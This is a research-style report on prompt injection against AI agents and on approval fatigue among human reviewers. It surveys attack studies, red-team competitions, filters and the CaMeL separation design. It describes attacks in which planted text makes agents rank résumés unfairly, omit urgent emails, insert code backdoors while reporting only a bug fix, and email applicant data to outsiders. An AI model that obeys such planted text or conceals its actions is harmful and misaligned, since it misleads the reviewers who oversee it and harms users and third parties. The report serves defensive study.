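# Prompt injection and approval fatigue in human review of AI recommendations

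## What human approval of AI output is, and how it can fail

In human approval of AI output, an AI system proposes something and a person decides whether it takes effect. For example, a recruiter checks a ranking of applicants before anyone gets an interview, or a programmer confirms a command before it runs on her computer. This practice, often called keeping a "human in the loop", appeals to employers and regulators because it leaves someone accountable and gives that person a chance to stop a mistake. The practice is widespread. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 AI systems in everyday use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations as the work proceeds. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants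 without human review.

In this report, a recommendation is anything an AI system gives a person to accept or refuse, such as a ranking, a summary, a diagnosis or a proposed action. An approval request is a message that asks a person to accept or refuse one recommendation, and the reviewer is the person who answers it. In some systems, a separate AI model, called an automated reviewer, answers in the person's place.

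Human approval works as a safeguard only when the request accurately describes what the reviewer is accepting and the reviewer actually examines it. Text that an outsider has planted in material the AI reads can make the request misleading, and a long run of requests can make the reviewer less careful. Planted text can have this effect because of how a language model takes in what it reads.

### One stream of text

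A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it. Everything it works on, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user wants summarized, arrives in that single sequence. Most software keeps instructions and data apart. For example, a website that looks up customers in a database can send the query and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs anything typed into the name field as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is no data or instruction, only the next token.

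Developers label each passage of a model's input by role (system, user, tool output), put separators around outside documents and add warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives part of the reason prompt injection works. The researchers trained small classifiers, called role probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model assigns to a stretch of text. They trained the probes on identical web passages placed inside different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on text that was worded like a user's message but labeled as tool output. On one model, the probe gave an 87.6 percent probability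 that the text was user text and a 9.3 percent probability that it was tool output. If the label had determined the role, those figures would have been near zero and near 100. A model can therefore treat a sentence on a web page as a request from the user because it is worded like one.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model in this respect, and that the work is to make the mistake rarer and less harmful.

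### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The harm the mistake can do depends on what the system can do. A model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps by using tools such as email, files or a browser. It starts each use of a tool with a tool call, which is structured output that names the tool and fills in details such as an address, a subject line and a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the loop. The application sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application then runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

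The model never runs tools itself. It requests a tool call, and ordinary code carries it out, which means the code can pause first and ask a person for approval. The result of each call goes into the same sequence as the user's instructions, so outside text can enter through every email the agent opens and every page it fetches. Some tools, including web search and web page fetching, run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished by the time the application receives the response. An approval step inside the application comes too late for those tools, so the developer instead decides whether to enable them in the first place.

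Willison (2022) proposed the name prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside showed that a passage submitted for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation. Willison chose the name for its likeness to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He later credited the name to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used the phrase on 13 May 2022 (Willison, 2025). In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early academic study, showed that simple handwritten inputs could divert GPT-3 from its task or make it reveal its instructions. These are examples of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing.

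Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions planted in material that an AI system reads for its user, which the system then follows. The attacker needs no access to the system and can simply leave text in a web page, email or shared file for someone's assistant to read. This is the variety that matters for human approval, because the reviewer is honest and wants the right result while a third party works against her. Greshake and colleagues describe the model as a layer between the user and the information, and say an outsider can manipulate it into giving a wrong summary or leaving out particular sources. A reviewer who reads only what the assistant writes cannot see the original information.

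Planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden text in about 1 percent of nearly 200,000 real résumés, and more than 90 percent of those insertions contained only keywords or claims. They classify these insertions as prompt injection, but strictly this is a different technique, because the system is weighing a false claim rather than following an instruction. A filter that looks for instructions will miss it.

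### Approving advice and permitting an action

Approving AI output can mean accepting advice, such as a ranking, summary or diagnosis, or permitting software to act, for example by sending a file, running a command or booking a flight. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated work tasks that include both kinds of approval. In some, participants choose a job candidate or prepare a medical report with an assistant's help, and in others an agent replies to their email or books their travel.

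Permission is the easier of the two to organize. The request can show exactly what will happen, such as which file will be sent to which address, and the reviewer can compare that with the task she set. If she refuses, the action isn't carried out. Some actions need no request because a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, prevents the harm in advance.

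Advice has no such gate, because a ranking starts to influence the reader as soon as she sees it, even if there is an approval button. To check the ranking, she has to go back to the résumés, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save her. If she rejects it, she still has to write a shortlist. A single request can also combine an action with advice. For example, a request to send interview invitations to three named applicants may accurately describe the agent's next step even if they are the wrong applicants to interview.

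### The misled reviewer and the inattentive one

Even an attentive reviewer fails when planted text has made the request misleading by changing the ranking, the summary or the stated reason for an action. An inattentive reviewer fails even when the request is accurate and the signs of trouble are visible. These failures need largely different remedies. Telling a recruiter to concentrate does not help if nothing on her screen shows the fault, and an accurate request does not help if she approves it without reading.

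Prompt injection and approval fatigue can both affect a single decision. For example, an assistant ranks ten résumés for an IT support job, writes a line justifying each ranking, and asks a recruiter to approve interviews for the top three. One résumé contains a sentence of self-praise that the software extracts but people can't see on the page. Influenced by this text, the assistant ranks that applicant second and gives a fluent justification. The recruiter could read the request carefully and find nothing odd. She could still find the problem by opening the résumés, which show that the second-ranked applicant has five years of experience and the fourth-ranked applicant has ten. But this is her fortieth shortlist of the week and the earlier ones looked fine, so she approves the request without opening them.

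Researchers have tested the assistant's part in this failure and the human reviewer's part separately. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the assistant's part by asking models to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job over 100 rounds, with one sentence added to a single résumé. Among equally qualified candidates, a sentence of praise raised the résumé by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. An instruction telling the model how to rate the candidate raised it by 4.1 and 2.4 places. When half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, praise helped less, but the instruction raised a five-year candidate by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2. The advantage shrank toward zero as more applicants added such sentences. Both models are well behind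 the best now available, so the figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today.

Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description, five résumés and an AI's recommendations, and to pick three people to interview. The researchers simulated the recommendations and in some versions made them favor applicants of a particular race. Participants who saw no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. Those who saw biased recommendations chose the favored group up to 90 percent of the time. But the researchers had matched the main candidates for quality, so participants who followed the AI were not ignoring an obviously better applicant. The study shows that recommendations can strongly influence people who have no strong reason to resist them, but it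 doesn't show that people miss plain errors.

Wilson's résumés contained no planted text, and Baxi's experiment had no human reviewer. In business, though, it is ordinary for planted text to reach an AI whose recommendations a person then reviews. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that a person makes every final screening decision at hireEZ, the recruiting company that supplied the résumés for Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team chose, on ethical grounds, not to test whether the hidden text had changed any real outcome.

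The recruiter's lapse can have several causes, which writers often run together:

- **Approval fatigue** is the fall in scrutiny as a reviewer answers more and more approval requests. It depends on volume, and volume can be high: Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task may produce dozens of requests.
- **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international report of that name, describes a trust that persists "despite contradictions". It can be at work on the very first request. Li and colleagues suggest that a person who has delegated a task tends to ask "Is this done?" where the recipient of an unexpected email would ask "Is this safe?"
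- **Habituation** is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. A warning icon beside every answer the assistant gives soon becomes part of the background, even for someone with few decisions to make.

A recruiter who approves her first shortlist on Monday morning without reading it is not suffering from fatigue, and sending her fewer shortlists will probably not change what she does.

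### Catch rate and false blocks

Anyone who wants to judge a review step needs to know how often it stops harmful requests and how often it stops harmless ones. A harmful request, in this sense, is one that the reviewer would refuse if she knew the facts, whether it presents distorted advice or an action that serves someone else. The definitions are short:

- catch rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests
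- unsafe approval rate = harmful requests approved ÷ all harmful requests = 1 − catch rate
- false block rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

A false block is the refusal of a harmless request. A reviewer can reach a 100 percent catch rate by refusing everything, or a false block rate of zero by approving everything, so neither rate means much without the other.

Suppose a reviewer answers 1,010 requests, of which 10 are harmful, with a catch rate of 80 percent and a false block rate of 5 percent. She refuses 8 harmful requests and lets 2 through. She also refuses 50 harmless ones, so 50 of her 58 refusals mistakenly hold up legitimate work. The overall share of approvals is a poor substitute for either rate, because here a flawless reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests, and one who approved everything without checking would approve 100 percent.

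An organization can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate from ordinary decisions, because nobody knows how many of the approved requests were harmful. It can measure the rate with a seeded test, placing harmless imitations of harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer refuses. The imitations have to match the type of failure being tested. If the flaw is visible in the request, an approval suggests inattention, but if the flaw appears only in the résumés the request is based on, an approval may mean only that the recruiter believed what was on her screen.

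## How planted text changes what the reviewer sees

In many products, the model that reads the outside material also writes the approval request or the explanation attached to it. Planted text that influences the model can therefore influence the request too, so the reviewer has to look for evidence elsewhere. Planted text can change a conclusion, keep facts out of a summary, make an agent misreport its own work, or set up earlier steps so that a harmless-looking request completes something the reviewer would have refused. Where she should look for evidence depends on which of these has happened.

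### An altered conclusion

The manipulated résumé ranking is the clearest example. It doesn't look wrong, because some applicant has to hold each position. The recruiter can open the résumés and see that an applicant is ranked too high, but to find out why, she also needs the text that the software extracted from each file.

Peer review is open to the same manipulation. In July 2025, journalists reported that some research manuscripts contained hidden instructions for AI tools that peer reviewers might use. A peer reviewer who accepts an AI-drafted assessment is in the recruiter's position. The journal editor is one step further away because she sees only the finished review.

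Sometimes the planted text isn't in any document the user is asking about. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now store facts about a user between conversations, so an instruction saved this way could affect a recommendation weeks later. Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All of them were real businesses, and one sold security products.

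Because the text arrives as the user's own message, even a model that perfectly separated user text from outside text would follow it. To detect it, a manager reading the assistant's comparison of suppliers would have to open the assistant's list of saved memories and look for entries she didn't create. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on a biased recommendation is invented. The 50 requests are attempts, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviors previously reported in its Copilot assistant no longer occurred.

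### Facts left out

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a simulated case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message, disguised as marketing, contains planted text. The assistant marks an email about a critical contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and presents the other emails normally.

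When planted text makes an assistant leave an email out of a summary, every statement in the summary can still be true, so checking the statements against their sources won't reveal the omission. The user would have to compare the summary with the inbox or with a list of the messages the assistant opened. Marking the email as read makes this harder, because it removes the cue that would usually draw her attention to it. A list of opened messages would show that the assistant opened eight and summarized seven, but to find a clause missing from the summary of one long contract, she would have to read the contract.

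### A false account of the work

An agent can also misdescribe a harmful action. In one example from Dziemian and colleagues, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and planted text directs it to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. If the agent complies but reports only that it fixed the bug, the reviewer sees a plausible account of work she asked for. They warn that a compromised agent may also invent a reason for a step unrelated to the task.

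The agent's report is model output, so planted text can shape it. The log of tool calls is better evidence, because the software that runs those calls can record them without relying on the model's description. A reviewer who wants to check the bug fix should read the changed lines of code and the commands the agent ran. But Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They say the same of the model's written reasoning, which the leading providers typically don't show users in raw form.

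### A harmless request that completes something forbidden

A request can be accurate and still be the last step of something harmful. For example, a reviewer might approve a routine invoice payment after planted text has supplied the account number. To catch this, she needs to know what happened earlier and where each detail came from, because reading the request more carefully won't reveal the problem.

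Planted text can falsely claim that someone has approved an action. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim isn't an instruction, and if it is true, the refund is proper. Neither the email nor the agent's log can show whether it is true, but a human reviewer can call the department head to check, which is one of the better reasons for having a human reviewer.

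Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how agents handle false claims of authority, using 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair stated that the assistant already had authority to send a reply, and the other did not. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to any of the emails. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight model well behind today's best, replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 percent of the others. The false claim added only about four points, so most of the failure came from the model's readiness to act on an email without its user's authorization.

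When a message contained more than one request, agents let permission for one carry over to another in up to 65 percent of cases, which is the worst result rather than the average. The experiments included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. A reviewer who approves "reply to the supplier" may therefore approve a reply that also grants something she never considered. To catch this, she would have to read the full outgoing message and any attachments.

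### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues used a competition to measure how often attacks of this kind succeed. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2 percent) succeeded.

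In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for work such as online retail, health care and finance. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, including simulated booking systems and approval workflows. Each scenario opened partway through an ordinary task. The participant controlled one passage in the material the agent would read next, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. The organizers chose actions close to the agent's task so that they wouldn't look out of place.

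In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of the action or the planted text. In some scenarios, the answer also had to mislead the user about what the agent had done. The researchers required concealment because users tend to read only the final answer and could undo an attack they noticed there. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an AI judge scored the answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a pass mark of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, 2 used only the judge and 7 used only the program, so the total of 8,648 includes some attacks that nobody tested for concealment. "Concealed" here refers only to the final answer, and the harmful action would still appear in the log.

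Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-using agents were the most vulnerable, at 4.82 percent, followed by computer-use agents at 3.13 percent and coding agents at 2.51 percent. General ability offered little protection, since the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant.

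Measuring attack success per attempt can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results for individual models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants never ran out of attacks that worked. When the researchers replayed 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. An organization that switches to a cheaper model can't assume that attacks developed against a stronger one will fail.

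The two checks also show how often a harmful action came with a clean answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16 percent of attempts, and its answer passed the judge in about 53 percent of those. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer passed 23.7 percent of the time. In many cases the judge found something in the answer that counted against the attack, though not always a visible warning, because some scenarios had other criteria. The judge was also looking for signs of compromise, which an ordinary reviewer might not notice.

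Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation and which tools the agent had used, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to discover or guess all of this. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output, and ran most of the models without extended reasoning.

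The bound applies only to the competition's conditions. The rates average beginners and experts, and the agents had only one turn, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several exchanges. A more capable attacker can also do better than the participants. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI ran an automated attacker, which it keeps for internal testing, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition. The attacker succeeded on 84 percent of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded on only a small share of them. That figure is a share of scenarios, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.5 to 8.5 percent of attempts.

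### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, the first quarter of 2026, April, June, July and August, and describes a three-week, large-prize contest aimed at agent products as companies ship them.

Gray Swan has also built a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, using attacks from the rounds in the first half of 2026. Anthropic published results from it in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the given number of attempts.

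| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another developer, and most of the others fell between 24 and 53 percent at 15 attempts. Newer models seem harder to manipulate, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the competition results. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked across several models, and Anthropic left out models that participants had targeted directly, because those typically do worse. Anthropic was also reporting on its own products. Its models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, though other safety filters redirected about 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model.

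The result also depends on which version of the benchmark a company uses. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced earlier figures in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the later version, with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8 percent. The testing setup also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

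A fixed set of attacks is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who adapts. Anthropic reports a separate coding test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker trained on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. Without Anthropic's prompt injection detectors, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26 percent of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, the success rate against the same model was 0.3 percent within 15 attempts.

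Even the models' ranking changed between the two tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the earlier benchmark (5.9 percent against 2.0 percent). In the adaptive coding test, with both models using extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 7 scenarios and against Opus 5 in 27. A buyer comparing models on one published percentage could easily pick the wrong one for her purpose.

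### Planted instructions on the public web

Google's post *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026) describes a search for planted instructions outside the laboratory. The researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They first searched for familiar prompt-injection wording, then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and finally checked the results by hand. The later steps were needed because most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

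Much of the remaining text was harmless or self-serving. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted to keep AI agents away or add context to summaries. A few pages contained text aimed at stealing data, including one that was evidently the site owner's experiment. Other pages contained commands meant to delete a user's files, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Google found little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

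Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the growth could be a handful of pages or thousands. The scan would also miss unfamiliar wording, and it would miss most social media because the archive skips sites that require a login.

For people who rely on AI advice, Google's search engine optimization category may be more important to watch than its malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction. The search engine optimization category includes text that tells an assistant to promote one business over its competitors, so the 32 percent rise in the malicious category doesn't count it. Such text is the most likely to alter a supplier comparison or a product recommendation, and it has the same aim as the buttons that Microsoft found.

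### Attempts, demonstrations and actual harm

The field studies show that people plant text for AI systems to read. Microsoft found companies doing it for marketing, Google found it on ordinary websites, and Zhang's team found it in real résumés. None of these studies traced a planted passage to a particular person's mistaken decision or financial loss.

Experiments show that planted text can change what a system does, but in these experiments the attackers had permission. OpenAI's most realistic test involved a vending machine that an AI agent ran in the company's office. According to Help Net Security, the automated attacker cut the price of a stocked item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and canceled another customer's order. These were real changes to a working system, but OpenAI had arranged the attack and reported the flaws afterward.

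The lack of documented losses is weak evidence that losses are rare. A successful attack of the kind the competition rewarded gives its victim no reason to complain. A company that buys from a supplier its assistant was told to favor may conclude only that it made a mediocre purchase, and a rejected applicant won't know that someone else's résumé contained a hidden sentence.

Investigating a suspicious decision months later is hard unless the organization has kept what the model read. A web page may have changed, and the user may have deleted a saved memory. An investigator would need the approval request, the log of tool calls, and the source documents and the assistant's memory as they were at the time of the decision.

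## What can be blocked before a request reaches the reviewer

Developers can deal with planted text in two main ways before it affects an approval request. A filter flags or removes passages in incoming emails, web pages and files that look like planted instructions. A separation design lets an agent use information from outside text but prevents that text from determining its actions. Filters are easier to add to an existing product, while separation gives firmer guarantees about what the agent will do. Neither gives a reviewer much assurance that a summary or a ranking is right.

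### How well filters recognize planted text

Most filters are small AI models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The filter scores each passage, and the developer picks a threshold above which the software blocks the passage or sends it to a slower check. Researchers often report a filter's quality as its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless passage. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

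Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters on their paired emails, which differed only in whether one clause claimed the assistant already had authority to reply. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, so neither did much better than chance. The emails contained none of the stock wording these filters are trained to detect, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. More training might enable a filter to detect claims of authority, but blocking every such claim would also block the true ones. Whether a claim is true depends on what the user has authorized, and the filters received only the email.

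A filter can also score well on a test for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that read a model's internal activity and flag tool results that seem to contain planted text. The probes add little computation because they reuse what the model computes anyway. Researchers usually test them by comparing moments when an agent has just read planted text with other moments from the same attacked runs. Kale and Vishwanath showed that seven simple numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on that test. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the point in a conversation where attacks usually appear.

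They then ran standard probes on the same moments from the same tasks, without the planted text. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80 percent of these clean cases across six open models. They also flagged 90 percent of harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Office assistants routinely read such instructions.

Adding clean versions and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced these figures to 17 and 33 percent. At a stricter threshold, the retrained probe caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent in applications covered by the probe's training data, and 82 percent in new applications. All of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

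Some developers instead train the agent's model to ignore instructions in outside text, which can make it less likely to warn the reviewer about an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked LLaMA-3.3-70B and SecAlign, a version of it trained this way, to summarize 4,300 emails containing planted instructions and report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email in response to the planted text, but the original reported 89.8 percent of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6 percent.

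### Attackers who adapt

Filters do much worse when an attacker can adjust to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that were repeatedly revised based on the system's responses succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

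Four of the 12 defenses were filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful passages were not obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much legitimate text. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat the defenses in every scenario tested.

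Unlike many real attackers, the automated attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt and had a large computing budget. Someone who plants a sentence on a web page and waits for an assistant to read it usually gets no such feedback. The 90 percent figure shows that a filter guarantees little against a determined attacker, but it doesn't estimate how many everyday attempts get through.

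### The case for an imperfect filter

People who favor layered defenses accept most of this and use filters anyway. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defense, because they block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker has to deceive both the filter and the agent. Filters handle unsophisticated attacks best, and the planted text that Google found on public websites was mostly unsophisticated.

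Suppose 100 of the documents an assistant reads contain planted text, and each would produce one manipulated request. Without a filter, a reviewer who catches 20 percent of manipulated requests approves 80 of them. If a filter stops 95 of the 100 documents, five manipulated requests reach her and she approves four. If the attackers have adapted so that 90 documents get past the filter, she approves 72. The filter is worth having in both cases, but it helps much less against attackers who have adapted to it.

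If the same filter wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,900 clean documents, it produces 99 false alarms alongside the 95 correct ones. If only one document in 10,000 contains planted text, the filter produces about 100 false alarms and catches at most one real attack. Sending every flagged document to the reviewer would give her mostly pointless extra requests, so it makes more sense to run a second automated check first.

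Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, rejects this kind of reasoning for security. He argues that 99 percent detection is "a failing grade" because an attacker's job is to find the 1 percent that gets through. His objection is strongest where one successful attack is enough to cause serious harm, as with a large payment or a leaked customer database. It is weaker for a company that reads hundreds of supplier pages a month and wants fewer of its comparisons skewed.

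### Separating instructions from data

Willison proposed a different approach in 2023. One model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text, while a second model reads outside text but has no tools. Google DeepMind developed the idea into a system called CaMeL, which it described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

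1. The planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The program specifies that the answer must be in the form of an email address.
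4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. CaMeL calls such records capabilities, and they can also state who may read a piece of data.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is on the user's trusted list, it sends the reminder. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Planted text in the email can't make the assistant forward the inbox, because the program has no step that forwards anything. The text could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this weakness, and the last two steps deal with it. The reviewer receives a request only when a sensitive step depends on data from an untrusted source, and the software can identify that source.

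She can also inspect the whole plan before it runs, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. This is more practical when plans are short. Plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged about 52 lines of code and four branches, but when Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, the plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. Few reviewers would read that much code to approve a change to a spreadsheet.

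### What CaMeL achieves and costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security company SentinelAI, reports that CaMeL initially completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on each agent.

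That average combines very different results across models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks. CaMeL doesn't rely on recognizing attacks, so new wording should affect its protection much less.

The remaining 0.2 percent came from messages between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained planted text, and another put the resulting summary into its instructions to a third. The third agent treated everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack succeeded even though CaMeL protected each agent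 individually. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed outside data between agents through a separate channel, no attack succeeded. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product keeps outside data separate when one agent hands work to another.

The main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model has to settle on a program before it knows what the data contain, so the agent can't add a step when a file shows that one is needed. Foerster and colleagues' version for computer use kept up to 57 percent of a leading agent's performance with five attempts at each task, and about 28 percent with a single attempt.

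CaMeL can also bring approval fatigue back. In a passage Willison quotes, its designers say that users must write and maintain the security policies, and they name user fatigue as a difficulty. A strict policy will trigger a prompt for every unfamiliar recipient. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) note that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

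A policy that refuses actions instead of asking a reviewer can block legitimate ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a system that cuts off all influence from outside text will ignore genuine approvals, such as the department head's in their refund example, along with false ones. They also argue, informally, that any fixed rule must either block some legitimate actions or allow some attacks, because an attacker can always supply a false context in which the action would be proper.

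### Why protecting actions does not protect advice

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to read invoices from three suppliers, one of which contains planted text, and recommend which supplier to keep. Under CaMeL, the planning model has written a program that reads the invoices, compares them and reports back, so nothing in the invoices can cause an unauthorized payment. But the second model has to read the invoices to compare them, and the planted text can make it omit a late fee or call that supplier the cheapest. The manager then receives a bad recommendation even though the program ran as planned.

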